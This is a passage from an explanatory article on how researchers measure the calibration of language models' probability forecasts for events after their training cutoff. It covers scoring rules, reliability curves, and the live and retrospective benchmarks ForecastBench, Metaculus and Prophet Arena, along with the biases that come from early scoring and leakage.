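# Calibration of language model probabilities on events after the training cutoff

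## What is measured: forecasts, cutoffs and calibration

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word (a *token*). That text ends at some date, but people can still ask the model about later events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates in the spring, who will win an election, or which team will win a title. The model can answer with a probability, which anyone can compare with the outcome once it is known.

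*Calibration* is a property of many forecasts taken together. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events it puts at 70% happen, about 10% of the events it puts at 10% happen, and so on. Calibration is only one part of forecasting well, and it is different from beating human experts.

Some AI safety researchers hope to get useful work out of powerful models by using them purely as predictors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes this approach, which depends on the models' probabilities for things the training text cannot contain. If a model gives a 2% probability to disasters that happen 10% of the time, people who rely on it will underestimate the risk.

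### One question on a timeline

Suppose that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 answers the question "Will the Boston Celtics win the 2025–26 NBA championship?" on 1 October 2025. The question is adapted from an example in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gives March 2025 as the end of the model's training data, a best estimate based on the release notes.

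| Date | What happens | Term |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The training data ends | Training cutoff |
| August 2025 | Anthropic releases the model | Release date |
| 1 October 2025 | The model makes its forecast | As-of date |
| June 2026 | The finals settle the question | Resolution date |

A forecast's *staleness* is the time between the training cutoff and the as-of date, here about six months. Its *horizon* is the time between the as-of date and the resolution date, here a little over eight months. The forecast may use only information available by the as-of date. Researchers run a *live test* if they record the answer in October 2025 and wait until June. They run a *retrospective test*, or backtest, if they ask the question after the finals and treat the answer as if it had been given in October. A backtest risks *leakage*, which is any route by which later information reaches the forecast.

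The training cutoff is the least reliable of these dates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish it to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, not to guarantee to forecasting researchers that the training data contains nothing later. The date may describe only the main body of training text, while material the developer collected later contains some information about the following months. Some developers give no date. The release date is a firmer upper bound on how recent the model's information can be, provided nobody adds newer facts to the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation.

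Cutoffs also differ from model to model. Li and colleagues test six models and count a question as post-cutoff for all of them if it resolved on or after 30 June 2025. But they list later cutoffs for three of the models (July 2025, August 2025 and January 2026), so some of the "post-cutoff" questions may fall inside those models' training data.

Why insist on events after the cutoff in the first place? Because a correct answer about an earlier event may be a prediction or a memory, and the answer alone cannot settle which. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, make this point formally: once a model has trained on the outcomes, its outputs fit both explanations. They also ran a simple experiment. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a cutoff of October 2023, to ignore everything after 2010 and to forecast whether US growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It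 was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% after, so the instruction did nothing visible. Past its real cutoff it was right 40% of the time. (That last number rests on a handful of quarters, so it is rough, but the drop is not subtle.)

Recalling outcomes makes a model's calibration figures as misleading as its accuracy figures. The model can assign 99% probability to whatever happened, and its probabilities will match the observed frequencies almost perfectly, but that match doesn't show how it handles real uncertainty.

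### From model to probability

A *base model* has been trained only to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. A *tuned model* is a base model that its developer has trained further on examples of instructions, on human preferences, or by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The chat assistants that most people use are tuned models.

A model's *stated probability* is the number it writes, such as 12%, when asked how likely an event is. Prophet Arena collects forecasts this way, along with a short rationale. Researchers sometimes ask for a coarser answer. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) had the model answer yes or no and rate the likelihood from 1 to 10, then rescaled the rating to run from 0 to 1.

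A *likelihood-based probability* is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to every token in its vocabulary before producing the next one, rather than from a number the model writes. Suppose it gives 0.09 to "Yes" and 0.66 to "No", with the rest spread over other tokens. Then the probability of "yes", given that the answer is one of the two, is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.66) = 0.12. This works less well on tuned models, which tend to open with "Sure" or "Certainly", so their first-token probabilities reflect a conversational habit as well as the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that these first-token probabilities poorly match actual accuracy.

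For longer answers, some researchers average the probabilities of all the tokens. That average measures how predictable the wording was, so it is hard to justify treating it as the probability of an event.

Counting sampled answers avoids the problem of wording. Researchers ask the model an open question, such as "Who will win the title?", a hundred times and group the answers by meaning. If twelve of them name Boston, the model's probability for Boston is 0.12. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure on general knowledge questions, where "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" must count as one answer. The share estimates the total likelihood that the model gives to all phrasings of an answer, so it is also a likelihood-based probability.

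Researchers differ in which probability they check. Nakkiran and colleagues check the model's confidence in its most frequent answer, while forecasting researchers usually check the probability of "yes". For a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 0.2 is equivalent to a confidence of 0.8 in "no". But a model that generally leans towards "yes" can look well calibrated on a plot of its confidence and poorly calibrated on a plot of its probabilities of "yes".

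### The reliability curve and the calibration error

To check calibration, researchers sort forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each bin they compute the average forecast, *p*, and the share of events that happened, *f*. Plotting *f* against *p* gives the *reliability curve*. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, where *f* = *p*. An overconfident forecaster's curve is flatter than the diagonal, because events with high forecasts happen less often than predicted and events with low forecasts happen more often.

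The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, boils the plot down to one number. With *n* questions in a bin and *N* in total,

ECE = sum over bins of (*n* / *N*) × |*f* − *p*|.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal of a reliability diagram, with each bin weighted by the number of forecasts it contains. An ECE of 0.05 means that forecasts differ from the observed frequencies by five percentage points on average.

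Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) argue in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* that reliability plots made by binning and counting are unstable, because arbitrary choices of bins can change the plot. They instead have an algorithm choose the bins, requiring only that the fitted curve never slopes downward.

### Scores for single forecasts

ECE exists only for groups of forecasts. The *Brier score* and the *log score* grade each forecast separately and then average. Code the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let *p* now be the forecast for a single question:

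Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Log score = average of −[*o* ln *p* + (1 − *o*) ln(1 − *p*)]

In this form, lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. Some papers drop the minus sign from the log score, and then higher is better. The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. For a forecast of 0.8 on an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.64 and the log score is 1.61. At 0.99, the Brier score rises to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the log score rises to 4.61. At exactly 1, the log score is infinite.

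Both scores are *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. They are also *strictly* proper: every other forecast has a worse expected score. For the Brier score the algebra is short. If the true probability is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster controls only (*p* − *q*)², which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast falls on the right side of 50%, is not strictly proper, because any forecast on the same side of 50% as the true probability also has the best expected accuracy. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event whose true probability is 0.6. Alice forecasts 0.6 and Bob forecasts 1. Both forecasts are above 50%, so both have an expected accuracy of 60%, but Alice's expected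 Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

### Murphy's decomposition, worked through

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts, one of which is calibration. Take 100 questions on which a model uses only two numbers:

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happen | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 35 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 15 | 0.3 |

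Fifty of the 100 events happen, so the *base rate*, the share of questions that turn out "yes", is 0.5.

The *calibration term* is the average squared gap between forecast and observed frequency, and it is zero when calibration is perfect. The gap is 0.1 in each bin, so the term is 0.1² = 0.01.

The *discrimination term* is the average squared distance between each bin's observed frequency and the base rate. The frequencies 0.7 and 0.3 are both 0.2 from the base rate of 0.5, so the term is 0.2² = 0.04. It measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not, and higher is better. Murphy called it "resolution", which is unrelated to the date a question resolves.

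The *outcome variance* is *b*(1 − *b*) for a base rate *b*, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It depends on the questions alone, and no forecaster can change it. Putting the parts together:

Brier score = calibration − discrimination + outcome variance = 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22.

Direct counting gives the same result. Seventy forecasts lean the right way and cost 0.04 each, thirty lean the wrong way and cost 0.64 each, and the total of 22 over 100 questions is 0.22. (The match is exact because all the forecasts in a bin are identical. When a bin lumps together 0.71 and 0.79, small leftover terms appear.)

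The ECE in this example is 0.10, because both bins miss by 0.1. Yang and colleagues loosely equate ECE with Murphy's calibration term in a footnote, but ECE averages the gaps, while Murphy's term averages their squares and is 0.01 here.

The example also shows that miscalibration can have little effect on a Brier score. Changing every 0.8 to 0.7 and every 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the ECE from 0.10 to zero, but lowers the Brier score only from 0.22 to 0.21. A miscalibration of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed in a study that reports only Brier scores.

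*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to proper scores in general. For the log score, the same 100 questions give 0.028 for calibration, 0.082 for discrimination and 0.693 for the uncertainty in the outcomes. Discrimination is subtracted, so the total is 0.028 − 0.082 + 0.693 = 0.639.

### How far chance alone moves a bin

Imagine a perfectly calibrated model that gives 0.8 to 25 events. On average 20 of them happen, but luck moves the count around. The standard error of the observed frequency is

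√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08.

So an observed frequency anywhere between 0.64 and 0.96 is unremarkable, since it is within two standard errors. Even an ideal forecaster's reliability curve will deviate well from the diagonal with 25 events per bin. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 requires 400 events in the bin. In the worked example above, with 50 events per bin, each gap of 0.1 is about 1.8 standard errors, which is only weak evidence of overconfidence for either bin alone.

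The formula assumes that events are independent. Forecasting questions often aren't, and the formula then understates the uncertainty. Prophet Arena's evaluation covers 72,136 yes-or-no questions, but they belong to only 1,367 events, and a single surprise champion settles the questions about every team. Paleka and colleagues raise the same concern about elections, since the 2024 US presidential vote shifted the outcomes of many political and economic questions about 2025 in the same direction.

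ECE also takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. With 250 questions spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average ECE of about 0.06. The same value on tens of thousands of independent questions would be real miscalibration, so an ECE is hard to interpret without the sample size. *CHAIN* (2026), which presents a forecasting method, checks calibration error with four estimators, including one that puts equal numbers of forecasts in each bin and two that correct for small samples.

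### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster can be calibrated but nearly useless. On the 100 questions above, answering 0.5 every time gives an ECE of zero, but this forecast has no discrimination because it assigns the same probability to events that happen and events that don't. Its Brier score is 0.25, worse than the miscalibrated model's 0.22.

Paleka and colleagues give a sharper example, in which forecasters estimate the probability that each of 100 cardinals in a conclave will become Pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Exactly one of the 100 becomes Pope, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster, who has followed church politics, gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. She is miscalibrated in both groups, because 20% of the front-runners and none of the others become Pope.

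| | 1% for everyone | Front-runners favoured |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | about 0.01 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| Log score | 0.056 | 0.032 |

She is plainly the better forecaster, and both proper scores rank her first. Only ECE prefers the person who knows nothing.

Paleka and colleagues conclude that calibration can penalize useful forecasting. It does in this test, but largely because there is only one conclave. The forecaster gave five front-runners a 10% chance each. At most one of them can win, so the observed frequency in that group can only be 0% or 20% and cannot match her 10%. Over many conclaves, she would be very nearly calibrated if one of her five front-runners won about half the time. The penalty also depends on the bins. With ten equal bins, the first running from 0 to 0.1 inclusive as in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), all 100 of her forecasts fall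 in one bin, and her ECE drops to 0.00025.

The two kinds of measure can also rank forecasters differently in real data. In Yang and colleagues' results, Meta's model Llama-4-Scout has a lower ECE than the prices on the prediction market that supplied the questions (0.060 against 0.069), but a clearly worse Brier score (0.219 against 0.187). The model's probabilities matched frequencies slightly better than the market's prices did, but were less informative.

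### Brier scores and base rates

Raw Brier scores aren't comparable across question sets whose outcomes differ in variance. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate *b* has an expected score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 when half the questions resolve "yes" and 0.0475 when 5% do. So a model that scores 0.06 on the rare events does worse than this forecaster, while a model that scores 0.20 on the evenly split questions does better.

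Averaging scores across coin-toss questions and questions about rare events can produce a misleading ranking. Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark with 50 questions of each kind. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly, scoring 0 on them, but does no better than chance on the coin tosses, scoring 0.25, for an average of 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.10. The benchmark ranks the second forecaster higher, though perfect foresight about rare events may be far more useful to people who have to prepare for them.

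Forecast horizon has a similar effect. A question can be very uncertain a week before it resolves and nearly settled a few hours before, so Brier scores improve for any forecaster as the resolution date approaches. Yang and colleagues discard every forecast made within three hours of resolution for this reason, and use market prices at the time of the forecast as a reference for difficulty.

The usual remedy is to compare each model with a constant base-rate forecast on the same questions. Li and colleagues do this for 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On their later questions, the base-rate forecast scores 0.216, where lower is better. Four Claude models score between 0.183 and 0.192, so the best of them reduces the base-rate forecast's error by about 15%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores 0.234, which is better than the 0.25 from always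 guessing 50% but worse than the base-rate forecast. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because the base rate is calculated from the outcomes of the test questions and the models weren't told what share of the answers would be "yes".

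## Live tests: forecasts recorded before the outcome exists

In a live test, the outcome doesn't exist yet, so researchers don't have to trust a developer's stated cutoff, and no search tool can find the answer. But they have to wait for the outcome, and several of the problems with live tests come from attempts to shorten the wait.

### One round of ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated live test that the Forecasting Research Institute still runs. Every two weeks it sends out a set of yes-or-no questions. The original rounds had 1,000 questions, half of them about pairs of events, and current rounds have 500.

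Half of the 500 questions are *market questions*, copied from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other 250 are *dataset questions*, which a program writes by filling in templates with data from five sources: ACLED (a database of armed conflict and protest), FRED (US economic statistics), DBnomics (other statistical series), Wikipedia and Yahoo! Finance.

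Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, give examples from the round of 28 September 2025. One market question asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. One dataset question asks whether the Philippines will have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over the preceding year. That round ran as follows:

| Date | Step |
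|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | The system fixes the questions and stores the current market prices |
| 28 September, 00:00 UTC | Teams receive the questions |
| 28 September, 23:59 UTC | Forecasts are due |
| 5 October | The 7-day dataset forecasts come due |
| 28 October | The 30-day forecasts |
| 27 December | The 90-day forecasts |
| 27 March 2026 | The 180-day forecasts |
| 28 September 2026 | The one-year forecasts |
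| 2028, 2030 and 2035 | The three-, five- and ten-year forecasts |

For each market question, a model makes a single forecast of how it will finally resolve. For each dataset question, it makes up to eight forecasts from the same as-of date, one for each horizon, ranging from a week to ten years. Every night the system checks for new outcomes and updates the scores.

There are two main leaderboards. On the baseline board, models answer without tools or market prices. On the tournament board, teams may use any method, including search, extra training and combinations of models, and the questions come with the stored market price.

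### Adjusting for difficulty

A model released in 2026 answers different questions from one released in 2024, so ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty.

For market questions on the tournament board, difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose a model's forecast is 0.2, the market price is 0.4, and the event doesn't happen. The model's squared error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.16, so the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12. A negative score means the forecast was more accurate than the market price. Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench uses a regression that splits each squared error into a part for the forecaster and a part for the question (a *two-way fixed effects* model), then subtracts the question's part. The overall score gives market and dataset questions equal weight.

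Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown the result as a *Brier Index*. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so perfect foresight scores 100 and constant answers of 50% score 50. (The square root does some damage. For a single forecast it turns the squared error into the plain distance between forecast and outcome, and then someone who believes 70% gets the best expected index by answering 100%. Averaging over many questions before taking the root makes this mostly harmless.)

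In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous author Dominus (2026) works through the calculation for the human comparison group, 39 *superforecasters* (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) who answered one set of questions in July 2024. On the 57 market questions from that set that had settled by August 2026, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions, 0.0769, which gives an adjusted score of 0.0596 and an index of 75.6. The same forecasts had an index of 80.3 four months earlier. The index fell because newer questions had raised the average difficulty.

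Subtracting the market's Brier score from the model's removes the outcome variance term in Murphy's decomposition, which is the same for both because they forecast the same questions. This makes the difference a better measure of calibration than a raw Brier score, but it still combines calibration with discrimination. A model can score worse than the market because events it gives a 70% probability happen only half the time, or because it is well calibrated but has less information.

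### Borrowed probabilities

Market questions bring another complication when the prompt includes the market price, which is itself a forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the best model on market questions, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference from the price was half a percentage point. A reliability curve for those forecasts would mostly measure the calibration of the markets.

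Dominus estimates that a forecaster who submitted the supplied price unchanged every time would have had a Brier Index of 70.93 in August 2026. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored at or below that. ForecastBench runs its own models twice on identical questions, with and without the price. Their median market index was 51.5 without the price, barely above the score for always answering 50%, and rose to 68.1 when the price was supplied. These models would therefore have done better to copy the price than to adjust it.

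The figure of 51.5 is hard to interpret as a measure of calibration. Half of the settled market questions had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1. A model will score badly on these if it repeatedly gives 35% to near-impossible events or if it makes a few confident mistakes, and the index doesn't distinguish between the two.

Leaving the price out of the prompt may not keep human forecasts from the model either. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system with a search engine can find the relevant market itself, and that its training data may include older human forecasts on the same question. The stored prices are ten days old when forecasts are due, so a model with search can improve on them by looking up the current ones. Over 3,175 settled questions, Dominus reports a Brier score of 0.0843 for the stored prices and 0.0767 for the due-date prices.

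A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that the model copied the price, because two competent forecasters should often agree, particularly when the answer is nearly certain. But the baseline board is cleaner evidence of the model's own calibration, and the Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the board.

The forecasting platform Metaculus takes a different precaution in its bot tournaments. It pays ten experienced forecasters, whom it calls Pros, to answer some of the same questions, and hides their forecasts from the bots.

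### What the live benchmarks publish on calibration

Very little, given how many forecasts they have collected.

| Live test | Sample | Published measure | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | 33 rounds by August 2026, now 500 questions each | Brier score and Brier Index | Accuracy scores only |
| Metaculus bot tournament | 173 bots, 297 questions, January to May 2026 | Peer and head-to-head scores | Accuracy scores only |
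| Prophet Arena | 23 models, 1,367 events settled before 11 October 2025 | Brier score, ECE, betting returns | ECE and reliability diagrams |
| FutureX | Live events, 2025 | Accuracy of one predicted outcome | None, because models give no probabilities |

ForecastBench is the most frustrating case, because its forecasts are public and anyone could draw reliability curves from them. (A later section on leakage through the model's own knowledge covers a reanalysis by Zhang and Stadie.) ForecastBench's headline result of 2026 concerns accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

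Metaculus reports peer scores, which compare a forecaster's log score with those of other participants on the same questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, the best bots as a team scored 1.25 points below the Pros on 99 shared questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. This difference doesn't show whether events the bots gave a 70% chance happened 70% of the time. In an earlier tournament, the bots' forecasts were closer to 50% than the Pros' were (see the section on base and tuned models).

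Metaculus's 297 questions are too few for a precise calibration curve. Even if all of them were yes-or-no and a bot's forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold only about 30 forecasts. For forecasts near 0.7, the standard error of the observed frequency would be about 0.08, so only a gap of about 16 percentage points between forecast and observed frequency would stand out. Adding more bots wouldn't help much, since they all answer the same questions.

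Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots in the tournament with the same prompt and different models, so a calibration study could use them to compare models with most of the rest of the setup held constant. The prompt requires the model to state the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer. It also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Any calibration curve from these bots would therefore reflect these instructions as well as the model.

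Prophet Arena is the only source of calibration figures in this group. It adds 20 events a day, which came from the prediction market Kalshi for the published evaluation. A search agent built on GPT-4o gathers news about each event, and every model receives the same news and market prices. The models then give a probability for each possible outcome at several times before the event resolves.

Yang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.041 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, 0.042 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 0.043 for xAI's Grok 4 and 0.067 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all 23 models, the strong ones typically score 0.05 or lower and the weaker ones score between 0.06 and 0.2. OpenAI's o3 has the lowest ECE. Its reliability diagram resembles the worst model's in the middle range but differs at the ends, where o3's forecasts below 10% or above 90% are almost always right.

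On these events, a probability from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 was off by about four percentage points on average. That is encouraging, and copying prices can't fully explain it, since the market's own ECE was 0.069. But Yang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for ECE in their main comparison, though they do for Brier scores and returns, so the order of the top three isn't meaningful. Their Brier score weights every event equally, while their ECE weights every yes-or-no question equally, and there are about 53 questions per event. An event with hundreds of possible winners, nearly all of them easy "no" answers, therefore counts hundreds of times in ECE.

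The figures are for forecasts the model made with access to the news and the price, not from its training data alone.

### Resolution lag

Live tests are slow, and language models go out of date quickly. GPT-5 first took part in ForecastBench on 31 August 2025. Its seven-day forecasts came due on 7 September and its 180-day forecasts on 27 February 2026. By then, bots built on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were competing in Metaculus's spring tournament. GPT-5's ten-year forecasts come due in 2035, when the results will mainly be of historical interest.

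A leaderboard that ranks current models has to rely on short horizons, because longer forecasts have not yet come due. ForecastBench lists a model on its tournament board only after 50 days. A model that joins on day 0 can complete four fortnightly rounds in that time. By day 50, at most 1,000 of its seven-day dataset forecasts and 500 of its thirty-day ones have come due, and none of its longer ones have. Its market questions are limited to those that have settled by then.

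There is a faster, preliminary board, which covers dataset questions only. A system appears there once 225 questions have settled, usually after about ten days. With 250 dataset questions in a round, that amounts to most of one batch of seven-day forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* compares relying on this board to grading a student on the multiple-choice questions and skipping the essays. (Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter, but the point about question types is right.)

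The 50-day wait is based on how stable the rankings are. According to Dominus, the institute's own analysis found that around 70% of the top quarter on market questions stays in the top quarter after that time. Measuring calibration takes more data. If half of a model's market forecasts lie within 0.05 of 0 or 1, as the prices do, and the other half are spread evenly between, each round adds about 14 forecasts to a bin such as 0.65 to 0.75. A standard error of about 0.02 requires 400 forecasts in that bin, which would take 29 rounds, or more than a year of forecasting, plus the time the last questions take to resolve.

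And the wait can be long. Two years after the superforecasters answered their 90 market questions, 33 were still open.

Prophet Arena has less trouble with lag because most of its events are sports fixtures, which finish on schedule within days or weeks. It can therefore score new models quickly, but its results provide little evidence about forecasts of slow political or technological change.

### The bias of scoring early

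The tempting solution is to score whatever has settled so far. This can make a perfectly calibrated forecaster look badly wrong.

Suppose 100 questions of the form "Will this happen by the end of the year?" are asked on 1 January, and 30 of the events will happen. Suppose also that the *hazard* is constant, meaning that an event which hasn't happened yet is equally likely to happen in any given week. The share of events that haven't happened after *t* years is then 0.7^*t*. After three months this is 0.7^0.25 = 0.915, so about 8.5 questions have settled "yes".

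None of the questions have settled "no" yet, because a question can only settle that way at its deadline. An event that hasn't happened by March can still happen by December.

| Time since the forecast | Settled "yes" | Settled "no" | Frequency of "yes" among settled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 months | 16.3 | 0 | 100% |
| 9 months | 23.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 12 months | 30 | 70 | 30% |

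Suppose a set of questions asks whether various events will happen by the end of the year, and 30% of the events do. A forecaster who gave every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated. But only events that happen can be settled before the deadline, so at any earlier check the forecasts look 70 points too low. Early Brier scores, where lower is better, are misleading for the same reason. At three months, the calibrated forecaster scores 0.49, while someone who gave every event a 90% chance scores 0.01. At the end of the year, their scores are 0.21 and 0.57.

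In practice the error is usually less obvious, because researchers pool old and new questions. Combining one complete set of 100 questions with a second set that is three months old gives 38.5 "yes" answers among 108.5 settled questions, or an observed frequency of 35.5%. The resulting gap of 5.5 points looks like ordinary miscalibration, and the plot does not show that it arises because some of the newer questions have not settled yet.

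Some questions have the opposite bias. "Will the prime minister stay in office all year?" can settle early only as "no". Mixing the two kinds of question won't reliably cancel the biases, because the questions may fall in different probability bins.

In ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues originally avoided this problem by scoring each unsettled market question against the platform's latest crowd forecast instead of leaving it out. In the example above, 91.5 questions are still open after three months, and each now has a 23.5% chance of resolving "yes" in the remaining nine. If the crowd forecasts match that probability, the open questions contribute 91.5 × 0.235 = 21.5 expected "yes" answers. Adding the 8.5 that have already settled gives 30, which removes the bias.

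Scoring an unsettled question against its market price assumes that the price is a good estimate of the probability. When the price is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the score is (*p* − *q*)², without the *q*(1 − *q*) that the uncertainty of the outcome would add. A model that copies a price of 0.3 scores zero if the price hasn't moved, but its expected score once the question settles is 0.21. A forecaster's raw score therefore tends to get worse as questions settle, and until then it measures agreement with the market.

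The current tournament score seems to have dropped this treatment, because Dominus reproduces the superforecasters' published market score using only their 57 settled questions. If so, the bias can return. The question about Mars, for example, can enter the score before 2030 only if someone lands there. Subtracting the market's error doesn't remove the bias. If the market said 0.3 and the event happens early, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.48 better than the market, but the matching losses are counted only later, when other questions resolve "no". Nobody has published an estimate of the size of this effect on ForecastBench's market scores. It may be small, because so many of the questions were already nearly certain.

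Fixed horizons are the better remedy. ForecastBench's dataset questions concern the state of the world on a set date, so a yes or a no becomes known on the same day. When deadlines vary, researchers can group questions by scheduled deadline and score a group only when every question in it has settled. Grouping by actual settlement date would reintroduce the bias.

For retrospective tests, Paleka and colleagues similarly recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the scoring date. In those tests, a model that knows a question has settled can also infer the answer, a problem covered in the next section. Metaculus comes close to following this rule, since its tournament questions all settle within about five months. Prophet Arena follows it in part. Yang and colleagues selected events that had settled before 11 October 2025, which can bias the sample.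 But they count an event as settled only when all the questions under it are, so "Which people will Trump meet in 2025?" remains unsettled even after he has met several of them. Most of the sampled events are sports, so the remaining bias is probably slight.

### One election, many questions

Outcomes in a live test can still depend on one another. A model may forecast 100 events correctly because it understands the world, or because it correctly guessed one thing that decided most of them.

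Paleka and colleagues return to the 2024 presidential election and to questions about 2025 whose answers depended on who won. In September 2024, an honest forecaster would estimate the probability of each event under each possible winner and average the two, while a gambler would assume one winner and forecast as if that candidate had already won.

Suppose candidates A and B are equally likely to win, and each of 100 events has a 90% chance of happening if A wins and a 10% chance if B does. An honest forecaster gives every event 50%, while one who gambles on A winning gives every event 90%.

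| | A wins | B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster's Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gambler's Brier score | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Honest forecaster's ECE | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gambler's ECE | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The honest forecaster scores better on average but ranks lower half of the time. If several systems gamble and don't all back the same candidate, at least one of them is certain to finish ahead of her.

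ECE fares even worse than the Brier score here. When A wins, the gambler appears perfectly calibrated and the honest forecaster appears to be off by 40 points. As with the single conclave, the mismatch would fade only over many elections. (The result also depends on wording. If half of the questions asked about events that B would bring about, about half of the answers would be "yes" whoever won, and her ECE would be close to zero.)

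Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he chose his answers to maximize his chance of winning. They don't claim that language models do this on purpose, and think current models may be too inconsistent to sustain this strategy. Selection produces a similar result without any intention. If many models with different biases enter, the top model is likely to be one whose bias suited that year's events.

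Asking more questions about the same months adds little independent evidence. ForecastBench's 33 rounds aren't independent trials, because consecutive rounds forecast mostly the same period. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods and moving the as-of date as well as the resolution dates, so that any given election is still undecided in only one period. A live test of this kind would take years, and by then the models tested in the first period would no longer be in use.

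### Which topics fill the question sets

Calibration on one kind of event may not carry over to another, so the mix of topics matters. Paleka and colleagues criticised ForecastBench on this point, citing a table in its own paper that shows 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from ACLED, the conflict database. They also noted that the dataset questions follow a handful of templates, so answering them is closer to extrapolating a time series than to judging an unusual event.

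The figure is correct for the bank from which ForecastBench draws its questions. Models answer a different mix, because Karger and colleagues sample equally from each source. If that rule still holds for the 250 dataset questions in a round, about 50 come from ACLED, or 10% of the round's 500 questions.

Conflict questions make up a larger share of a pooled calibration curve. Each dataset question can have eight forecasts and each market question only one, so 50 conflict questions could account for 400 of a round's 2,250 forecasts, or 18%. On the preliminary board, which has no market questions, their share is about 20%.

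Market questions lean towards sport. In the table that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 468 of Polymarket's 914 questions are about sport. Prophet Arena is more lopsided, with 76% of its events in sport, 8% in entertainment and 7% in politics. Yang and colleagues reweighted their results towards a more even mix and found that the performance patterns held. This supports the comparison between models, but the sample has only about 100 political events, so it can't establish much about calibration in politics. The Metaculus tournament covers a wider range, from elections and law to health and space, but with 297 questions it has too few in any one category to check calibration there.

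The Forecasting Research Institute has announced new dataset questions for autumn 2026, a new round of superforecaster answers, and questions that ask for quantiles, such as the value a price has a 95% chance of staying below.

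## Retrospective tests: how the choice of questions can give away the answer

A retrospective test uses questions that have already settled, so researchers can score a model on thousands of them the same day, and can put the same questions to a new model on the day of its release. *Hindcast* (2026), which replays old prediction markets, defines the target as the probability a model would have given at the earlier date, before anyone knew the outcome.

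In a retrospective test, researchers choose the questions after the outcomes are known, so the questions may contain clues to outcomes that the model's training data never mentioned. The selection can also distort how often "yes" is the correct answer, which makes a reliability curve misleading even if the model doesn't use any such clues.

### From Autocast to present practice

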